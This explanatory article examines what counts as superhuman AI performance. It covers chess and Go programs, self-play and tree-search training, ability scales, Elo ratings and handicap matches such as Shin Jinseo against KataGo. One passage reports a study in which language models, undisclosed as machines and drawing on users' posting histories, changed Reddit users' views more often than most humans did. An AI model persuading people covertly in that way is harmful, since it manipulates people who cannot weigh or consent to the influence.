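# What counts as superhuman performance, and how far it extends beyond games with clear win conditions

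## What does it mean to call a machine superhuman?

In artificial intelligence, superhuman performance means results better than a stated group of people achieves on a stated task. The familiar cases come from games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Between 2015 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the world's best players of Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Chess programs on an ordinary phone can now beat any human player. Researchers and companies have since applied the word to protein chemistry, medical images, mathematics and persuasion, and in some of those fields nobody can say exactly what would count as winning.

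### How a machine learns to win

Many of the strongest game programs come out of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to a higher reward become more likely. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting, and so sits more often, learns in roughly this way. The reward is a number, and training increases it by adjusting the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions. "If the sky is grey, take the umbrella" is a simple policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values.

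Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. A simulator, a program that reproduces the rules of a task, lets a system make millions of them quickly and safely. Most games also require an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the system itself. Because the copy improves whenever the system does, practice never becomes too easy. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned this way without studying any human games.

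All of this depends on a win condition, a rule that determines whether an attempt succeeded without anyone having to judge it. Opening a combination lock has one because the lock either opens or stays shut. A wedding speech is an open-ended task, meaning it has no complete rule for success, so the guests have to judge it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put the same point in general terms. They describe a task environment as a combination of dynamics, which determine how the situation changes over time and in response to actions, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each change and action. A programmer can write down both exactly for chess, but nobody can do so for the wedding speech. The position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the optimistic case for the method, arguing that systems with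 well-defined objectives can pass human performance through self-play or large-scale simulation, without imitating people, though this claim depends largely on the objectives being well defined.

### The task, the conditions and the people

Like "taller," "superhuman" is incomplete without a comparison. Calling a machine superhuman requires specifying the task, the conditions and the group of people it is compared with.

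Small changes to a task can affect whether a machine counts as superhuman at it. *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, at first listed the team video game Dota 2 among the games that machines had mastered. OpenAI's program had beaten a top professional team in a best-of-three match. The essay dropped Dota 2 from the list after a reader pointed out that the match allowed only a small portion of the game's usual characters.

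The conditions of a comparison include time, tools and the number of tries. The essay's example is o3, an OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on a public version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles. The average worker on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, scores about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. The model comfortably beat the average worker on accuracy but would not have come close at equal cost. The 64% figure corrects the essay's chart, which showed about 75%, a number from a different and easier set of puzzles.

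People rarely work without tools, which also complicates the comparison with machines. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that a driver with no modern safety aids is a poor comparison for a self-driving car, because the realistic alternative is a person in a car that already has some.

That leaves the people. Five comparison groups recur, and they run from easy to hard.

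The loosest standard compares a machine with the average person. The newsletter One Useful Thing has used "superhuman" for performance "better than most humans", which is easy to achieve when few people have the skill. *Superhuman isn't well specified* points out that CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia, outperformed more than 99% of people when it appeared, because fewer than 1% of people are radiologists.

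Comparison with trained experts is a fairer test for professional work. CheXNet beat three of the four radiologists in its study, but four is a small sample. The essay also raises the question of whether a model is superhuman if a single gifted radiologist still outperforms it, and whether it matters if that radiologist has since retired or died.

In chess and Go, the standard for superhuman performance is the best individual player, usually the reigning champion. Some writers require more than a narrow win over that person. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, reserves "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans.

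A team can do more than a lone champion because it can divide the work and use equipment. Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The fixed date keeps the human standard from rising as better tools and textbooks make people more capable. Without a cut-off, people could in principle match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer.

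The last point of comparison is accumulated human experience, which is everything people have learned and recorded in a domain. In chess this means centuries of games, opening theory and annotation. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how correspondence players, who may take days over a move, consult databases of many millions of games and can look up every game played in a given opening. No champion remembers all of this, so a machine that beats the champion has beaten what one person can recall and apply under a time limit, which is much less than the recorded knowledge of the game.

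### A scale of relative ability

*Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, offers a finer vocabulary for grading a machine's ability within one domain relative to people, primarily those who build or operate it. Most of its examples come from chess.

| Threshold | Meaning | Example in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators cannot | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
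| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | A home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Equals exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above people, or wins in ways they do not understand | First signs in Go in 2017 |
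| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Checkers in 2007 |

"Efficient" is the least familiar of these terms. A companion entry, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, calls an agent efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. The idea is modeled on the stock market, where share prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction they are wrong this month. Similarly, an ordinary player should assume that a strange-looking move by a modern chess program is a good one. The companion entry allows that some humans, such as a grandmaster with hours to think, might find a better move than the program's. This is hard to reconcile with the scale's claim that chess had more or less reached efficiency by 2016, which the scale itself marks as needing a citation.

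*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) offers a way to make the question precise. Let P(H) be the performance of a person alone, P(A) that of the machine alone, and P(H + A) that of the two together. The person's gain from having help is P(H + A) − P(H). Synergy, which is harder to achieve, is P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the margin by which the pair beats its stronger member. Suppose a person scores 40, a machine 70 and the pair 65. The person gains 25 points from the machine's help, but synergy is −5 because the pair scores 5 points less than the machine alone. When the machine is the stronger partner, efficiency in Arbital's sense means that synergy is never positive.

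Correspondence chess is something close to this experiment, because players may use engines (chess programs) but still choose the moves themselves. In 2017 Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that a human had suggested and a computer had confirmed. Engines had overlooked it because, at shallow depth, the reply appears to win a piece. So people could still add something then. Edwards went on to win the 32nd world championship, which ran for more than two years and ended in 2022. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) records 14 draws and two wins, one thanks to an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Leaving such results aside, the other 120 games in the event produced only one win.

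Edwards attributes the change to new engines built on neural networks. The draws are only indirect evidence, because every game was between two people using engines, never between a person with an engine and an engine alone. Chess also probably ends in a draw whenever both sides play well. The 2017 Infinity Chess Ultimate Challenge offered a more direct comparison. An engine finished first, and the best human-machine pair finished third. This was one tournament, but its result is consistent with the draws and suggests that Arbital's date was a little early rather than badly wrong.

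A program need not reach the thresholds in the order the table lists them. A perfect tic-tac-toe program is optimal but not superhuman, because anyone can learn perfect play in an afternoon and then draw every game against it. In a more complex game, a program may beat masters easily, in a style that shocks them, and still occasionally play a move they can see is wrong. That program is strongly superhuman but not efficient, because a person who would lose to it every time could still help it by correcting such moves.

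### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up a different scale to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. "Superhuman", the top level, means outperforming 100% of humans. The percentiles count only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults, and CheXNet would get no credit for outperforming people who never trained as radiologists.

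Morris and colleagues rate Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Exceptional, one level below Superhuman. The Superhuman row includes AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, along with the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They describe the placings as approximate and do not defend each one, but Deep Blue's is easy to understand. It beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, a year after losing to him, which is weak evidence that it could beat every human. The gap between the top two levels is also wider than it looks, because ten thousand of every million skilled players are above the 99th percentile.

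This definition has its own odd consequences. A perfect tic-tac-toe program can never reach the top level, because it doesn't outperform anyone who knows the game. Any skill that people lack altogether qualifies automatically, because the human baseline is zero. Morris and colleagues mention communicating with animals as a possible example.

The levels have a second dimension, generality, with two columns headed "Narrow" and "General". Every game program sits in the narrow column. A system at the top level in the general column would be an artificial superintelligence, and in 2023 that cell was empty. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers a graded scale of generality instead. This change seems sensible, because a program that has mastered three board games is broader than one that has mastered only chess, but is still far from general.

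### Is the word too blunt to use?

*Superhuman isn't well specified* argues that the label reduces many dimensions to a yes or a no. These include strength and effort, and most tasks add others. The essay's best example is persuasion. A study on a Reddit forum found that language models changed people's views more often than most humans did. The significance of that result depends partly on how firmly people held those views. They also didn't know they were talking to a machine, and the models had read their posting histories, an advantage that would matter greatly to a salesperson but hardly at all to someone on television. A system might be superhuman at persuading people to donate $5 but very bad at persuading them to enter rehab.

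Vague definitions can have financial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, with an expert panel to verify any such announcement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform "humans" at most economically valuable work, without specifying which humans. The article also cites cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people change what counts as real intelligence each time a machine meets the previous standard. Naming the comparison group in advance offers some protection against such changes.

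*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* goes further and objects to any use of humans as the yardstick, because it confines testing to human tasks and human limits. This may be good advice for engineers, but a patient choosing between a machine's diagnosis and a doctor's still needs to know how the two compare.

The LessWrong essay itself answers the charge of bluntness by granting that the question has a clear-cut answer in chess. The machine still wins if the time limit changes, another player replaces the champion, or the engine runs on a cheap phone. The word "superhuman" does no harm when every reasonable choice of conditions gives the same result. In persuasion or radiology, the result depends on the conditions, so a narrower question is more useful. One reader of the essay suggests asking when a book written by AI will first make the New York Times bestseller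 list, which can be checked, rather than when a "human level novelist" will arrive.

Even in chess, a winning record doesn't show how much better the machine is, whether it would beat opponents it hasn't faced, or whether its skill carries over to other games. Manheim notes that a grandmaster playing a strong engine could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly superior. The best Go programs beat every professional who plays in the normal way, but they have lost to odd tricks that would not fool a person. Kung fu chess uses the ordinary pieces but lets both players move at once. A child who knows chess can start playing it straight away, while a chess engine would need new training first.

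## How did programs surpass recorded human play by playing themselves?

The first AlphaGo began by imitating people. DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using a collection that *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) puts at about 160,000 games. DeepMind then refined that network through self-play and trained another to predict the winner from a given position. A version of this program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016.

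AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, trained without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that learning from expert records can limit how well a system plays. Imitation training rewards a network for repeating an expert's mistake and penalizes it for preferring a better move.

### One network and a search

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, f, that takes a board position, s, and gives two outputs, so (p, v) = f(s). The first, p, gives a probability for every possible move. The second, v, estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Before training, the network's adjustable values are random, so both outputs are useless.

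Before each move, the program runs a tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. AlphaGo Zero's search runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a short sequence of possible moves. At every position in the sequence, the simulation picks the move with the highest value of Q + U.

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has hardly tried:

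U = k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, and k is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The search first visits moves with a high P. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, so Q matters more as the search goes on. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result is added to the averages of all the moves that led there, with opposite signs for the two players.

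The search can favor a different move from the one the network rates most likely. Suppose Black is choosing between moves A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Looking ahead gives an average value of −0.2 after A and +0.4 after B. In a real search these averages would change as the search went deeper, but here they stay fixed. Let k be 1, and let Q be zero for any unvisited move.

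| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A (a tie, so the highest P wins) |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B |

In the second row, for instance, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.10, while B, still unvisited, scores 0 + 0.3 × √1 / 1 = 0.30. By the seventh simulation, A has gone unvisited for so long that its bonus briefly outweighs its poor average, and the search visits it again.

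After eight simulations, A has two visits, B has six and C has none. Dividing by eight gives the probabilities π = (0.25, 0.75, 0). The network had rated A twice as likely as B, but the search makes B three times as likely as A. With these numbers, C would get its first visit on the 24th simulation, well within AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

### How the network learns from the search

The program plays both sides of a game in this way until it ends. The rules then determine the winner, and the program labels every position in the game with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position now comes with two targets, π from the search and z from the result. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

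loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

(z − v)² measures how far the predicted result was from the real one. The term with the logarithm is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the last term, θ stands for the network's adjustable values and c is a constant, 0.0001. This term discourages extreme values, which makes the network less likely to memorize particular games.

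In the example, suppose the network had given the position a value of +0.1 and Black went on to win. The value error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The error in the probabilities is −(0.25 × log 0.6 + 0.75 × log 0.3), or about 1.03 using natural logarithms. It would fall to its minimum of 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. Training therefore raises v a little and shifts probability from A to B. The next time a similar position arises, the network is more likely to suggest B before any search.

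### Why the improvement compounds

The search usually improves on the network's first choice because it tests that choice against the likely replies. Late in a game, some simulations reach the end, where the rules give the exact result, so no estimate is needed. Silver and colleagues found that their final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice without looking ahead, and 5,185 with the search. Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time.

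Training then transfers some of that extra strength to the network. The next search begins with better move suggestions and more reliable value estimates, so the same 1,600 simulations produce better moves, which become the next training targets. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that each round brings a small gain and raises the quality of the games used in the next. Plaat adds that self-play presents easier problems before harder ones, which speeds up training.

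Self-play does not guarantee progress, and whether it settles on good strategies depends on the game. As a precaution, DeepMind mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program would occasionally try moves it had dismissed. A new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one before replacing it.

The spread of knowledge backwards from the endgame, where the true result first becomes visible, can't fully explain how these programs learn. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tested this explanation with an open reimplementation of the method. Their program learned the first 60 moves a little more slowly than the rest, which fits the explanation, but it learned moves 61 to 120 at almost the same rate as moves 121 to 180.

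### The two training runs

DeepMind's shorter run lasted about three days, during which AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, under the same conditions as the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's specialized chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

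AlphaGo Zero's longer training run used a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games of self-play. The resulting program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs, so the match suggests that this human help was unnecessary, and perhaps even a handicap. It doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because the programs differed in other ways too.

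All of these matches were between programs. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman is that it beat programs that had beaten the best human players. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Tian and colleagues tested the general method directly by having an early version of ELF OpenGo play 20 games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The program won every game, even though it had 50 seconds a move and the professionals had unlimited time.

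Learning without human games still took an enormous number of games. Silver and colleagues say that humanity built up its knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years, and AlphaGo Zero also needed millions. Tian and colleagues estimate that their program, ELF OpenGo, required orders of magnitude more games than a professional plays to reach the same level. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a later program, KataGo, which learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, a program trained with the help of volunteers. KataGo also beat ELF OpenGo in 246 of 400 games at nine seconds a move.

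### What happened when the same network copied people

Silver and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the human moves in a large collection of games from KGS, an online Go server. This network played better at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves, so predicting good players and playing well are evidently different skills. On a separate set of professional games, it picked the move actually played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after the three-day run and 51.3% for the larger one after 40 days.

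ELF OpenGo also kept getting stronger during training after it had stopped becoming more like professional players in its choice of moves. Its agreement with professional moves leveled off early, at about 46%.

The KGS games came from amateurs, so a network trained only on champions might have done better. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their table lists a larger error for it, 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network. The result about playing strength doesn't depend on either point, but it shows only that self-play beat this particular form of imitation.

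### Openings that people already knew

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already known to Go players. It found several of the joseki, or standard corner sequences, that professionals use, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. Its choice of corner moves changed as it improved. After 10 hours of training, it favored a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner by playing on the third line from each edge. Professionals play that sequence too, but the program later abandoned it for a variation that was new to them.

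In chess, self-play stayed closer to established theory. AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human openings on its own. ChessBase reports that by the end of training AlphaZero preferred the Berlin Defense, which grandmasters already used heavily.

AlphaZero and human players arrived at the same opening in different ways. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), AlphaZero began by giving every first move equal weight and then narrowed its choices, whereas human players started with a small repertoire and widened it over several centuries. Because AlphaZero had no access to human games, its agreement with human players is independent evidence that many of the traditional openings are good.

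### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaZero needed only modest changes to the Go method. Chess games can end in a draw, so v became an estimate of the expected result, with a draw counting as zero. AlphaGo Zero had learned from rotated and mirrored copies of each position, but AlphaZero did not, because chess pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind also dropped the 55% test and updated a single network continuously.

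In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network from scratch for each. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. Plaat points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported DeepMind's first chess result in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected in a statement published by Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that each side had exactly one minute per move, which disabled the part of Stockfish that decides when to spend more time on a position. He also objected that Stockfish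 was a year old and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions, but still described both programs as superhuman.

The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported further criticism by Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. DeepMind had published only games that AlphaZero won and had not released the program, so nobody outside could check its weaknesses. He also objected to the difference in hardware and to the headline claim that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of learning. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games during those four hours, equivalent to about two years of work on a single chip.

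DeepMind reran the match for the full paper, published in 2018. Stockfish now had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. chess24 judged the new matches much more rigorous than the original.

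The critics were partly right. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, and AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to about 57%. The first match had exaggerated AlphaZero's margin, but AlphaZero still won the second.

The hardware still differed, because Stockfish can't use TPUs. *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's summary of the paper, compares each of the program's four TPUs to a high-end graphics card. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, about 60,000 a second against 60 million, and still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

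### Was it really "without human knowledge"?

Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge." In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) called such claims overstated. DeepMind's own papers let readers list what people still provided.

| What people supplied | What it did for the program |
|---|---|
| The rules, as an exact simulator | Gave the legal moves and the consequences of each one, both in practice games and inside the search |
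| A scoring rule | Gave every finished game a definite winner, even if the players stopped before settling their borders |
| The layout of the board | Matched the network's input to the grid, with extra inputs for rules such as castling in chess |
| The symmetries of Go | Turned each position into eight training examples (AlphaGo Zero only) |
| The network's architecture | Adapted a successful design from image recognition |
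| The search method | Balanced promising moves against neglected ones, with settings that DeepMind tuned in advance |

Some of these contributions greatly strengthened the program. Silver and colleagues compared network designs on a fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing the earlier AlphaGo's design with one from image recognition added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value predictions in one network added about 600 more. Human researchers found both improvements, and self-play would not have found them.

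Even so, the table contains nothing about which moves are good, such as sample games, opening books or rules of thumb about when to attack. The same basic design also worked in three quite different games, so it can't have contained many hidden hints about Go. The program learned without human games or advice about strategy, but saying it learned "without human knowledge" is accurate only if knowing how to build a learning system doesn't count.

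The exact simulator is the hardest item on the list to replace, because each search depends on knowing what position will follow every move.

### What self-play surpassed

AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play, but this doesn't mean it had learned everything people know about Go. In full games, it did better than programs that had beaten the best professionals and better than a similar program that had learned from human moves.

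Ladders are the clearest example. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, and the other tries to escape by extending the group one stone at a time in a zigzag across the board. If the group reaches the edge, it is captured, but if it connects to a friendly stone, it may be saved. Beginners learn this early, and after a few examples they can look along the diagonal and see how the chase will end. AlphaGo Zero learned to handle ladders only late in its training, long after it had learned much more sophisticated ideas.

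Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions and found that it never fully mastered them. Raising the number of simulations from 1,600 to 6,400 reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. They suspect that the network's design is poorly suited to the pattern, so that it memorizes particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. In the games against professionals, such weaknesses sometimes caused a sudden drop in the program's estimate of its own chances, but the professionals never kept the advantage.

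Strong play also doesn't prove that a move is correct. Go players have long studied life-and-death problems, in which they must determine whether a group of stones can survive every possible attack. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that programs like AlphaZero have not given definitive answers to some problems from *Hatsuyoron*, a classic collection. The study examines 83 problems solved by a different kind of program, which proves its answer by working through every reply that could affect the outcome.

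## How large is the machines' lead over the best players?

Once people can no longer win an even game against a machine, the results don't show how large its lead is. Ratings measure the lead by linking the machine to people through a chain of other opponents. Handicaps measure it by giving the person a head start large enough to make the games close again.

### What a rating gap predicts

The Elo system turns the difference between two ratings, d, into an expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

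expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players have d = 0 and an expected score of 1/2. A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points higher should score a hundred.

DeepMind rated the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. The 327-point gap gives AlphaGo Zero an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.8175)), or about 87%. It won 89 of their 100 games. DeepMind had calculated the ratings from games played at five seconds a move, so the slower match was a fair test of them.

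The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739, which is 1,446 points below AlphaGo Zero's. The formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would lose to it about one game in 4,100. Nobody has played enough games to check this. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat the same opponent 100–0, which fits the prediction, but a program that lost one game in 500 would also win 100–0 about 82% of the time.

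The link between programs' ratings and people's is weaker still. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Lee and the European champion, Fan Hui, in their calculation because games among versions of AlphaGo alone gave unrealistically high ratings. Lee won one game of five, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points. If he had won two, the gap would have been about 70, so a single game changes the estimate by about 170 points. Any error in the estimate carries over to every later program on the scale.

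Versions of one program also make similar mistakes. A new version that has practiced against its predecessor can become very good at punishing those mistakes, which raises its rating without improving its play against people as much. Elo gives each player one number, so it can't represent a program that beats all its rivals but has a weakness that a person can exploit. KataGo had such a weakness. Choi reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that an American amateur beat it in 14 of 15 games in 2023, which nobody would have predicted from ratings earned against other programs.

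### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Handicap games test the lead more directly. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Shin, playing Black, had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. KataGo received half a point of compensation for moving second, compared with the 7.5 or so that White gets in an even game. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who discussed the match with Donkeyspace blogger Lantz, values this head start at about 18 points.

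Shin also had more time. According to the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, says the time advantage was meant to make the chances roughly equal. Most people in the Go world expected less of Shin. They would have counted one win as a success, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which relayed a report from the South Korean agency Yonhap in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

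KataGo opened the first game by approaching a corner from an unusual distance. According to Morse, Shin thought this meant the program was trying to exploit him rather than play its best moves. He played too cautiously, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the center. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026) that he resigned after 245 moves.

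Two days later Shin chose the "flying knife," a long, notoriously difficult corner sequence. He had memorized the correct replies by studying with KataGo, so he could play it without mistakes. It also filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that he had briefly thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. Segye Ilbo's report, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026), describes him as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game.

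In the deciding game Shin avoided fights and won by 11.5 points. He gave up only about seven points of his head start, and Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those deliberately, playing slightly worse moves to get a simpler position.

### What the match can and can't show

Morse says that FineArt, another leading Go program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals at two stones. If Shin had the same 10% chance of winning each game against KataGo, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. With a 30% chance he would do so about 22% of the time, and with a 50% chance, half the time. So Shin probably did better than a typical professional does in those casual games, but three games are too few to tell whether he was KataGo's equal at two stones.

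Time limits could explain part of the difference. FineArt's opponents get one minute a move, while Shin had hours to check his calculations. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, which came to at most 48 minutes in the second game, which lasted 290 moves by Segye Ilbo's count. More time would probably have made KataGo stronger.

KataGo also has a mode for handicap games, which Morse understood to be off or turned down for this match. To train this mode, its developers matched a copy of KataGo that ran many simulations per move against one that ran fewer. The stronger copy learned to choose aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would be unlikely to answer correctly. Morse thinks this mode would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin and might have changed the result.

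The American amateur beat KataGo three years before Shin did, and without a head start, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was wrong to report that Shin was the first human to defeat it. Shin's wins also don't mean that he would have a real chance in an even game. Morse points out that the seven points Shin gave up in the last game are about what White normally gets as compensation, but he doesn't believe this means an even game would be close. With an 18-point lead, Shin could trade points for safety, but in an even game he would have no points to spare.

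The match therefore suggests that KataGo's lead over Shin was about two stones or a little less when it had little time to think and wasn't using its handicap mode. Its lead at full strength is probably larger. According to Morse, the sponsors hope to hold a match every year and may gradually remove KataGo's restrictions. Removing them one at a time would show how much each one affects the lead.

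The margin also depends on the program and the player. In the last match of his career, Lee Sedol faced HanDol, a South Korean program. The Korea Times reported that he won the first game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third.

### Chess without a rook

In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without one or more pieces. Several versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, play this way on the website Lichess. Losing a rook for nothing would normally decide a game between masters, and losing a queen would decide one between good amateurs.

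Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports three matches between Leela Chess Zero and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players and a specialist in fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* covers a November 2025 event with slower games, in which club players and masters faced Leela for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes an open challenge in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster, was the only titled player to finish ahead of Leela in that challenge.

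| Leela's handicap | Human side | Time limit | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes a game) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drew the match |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

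Using the Elo formula in reverse converts such results into a rating. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points from 31 rook-odds games, or 71%, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. That score corresponds to a lead of 155 rating points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321, about the level of a strong club master. It played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games at once.

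In blitz, the same version of Leela scored 75% at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. That gives it a rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's report attributes most of this difference to people playing much worse when they have little time. Leela is therefore superhuman without a rook in blitz but not in slow chess, where the report estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would break even. At knight odds, the estimate rises to about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

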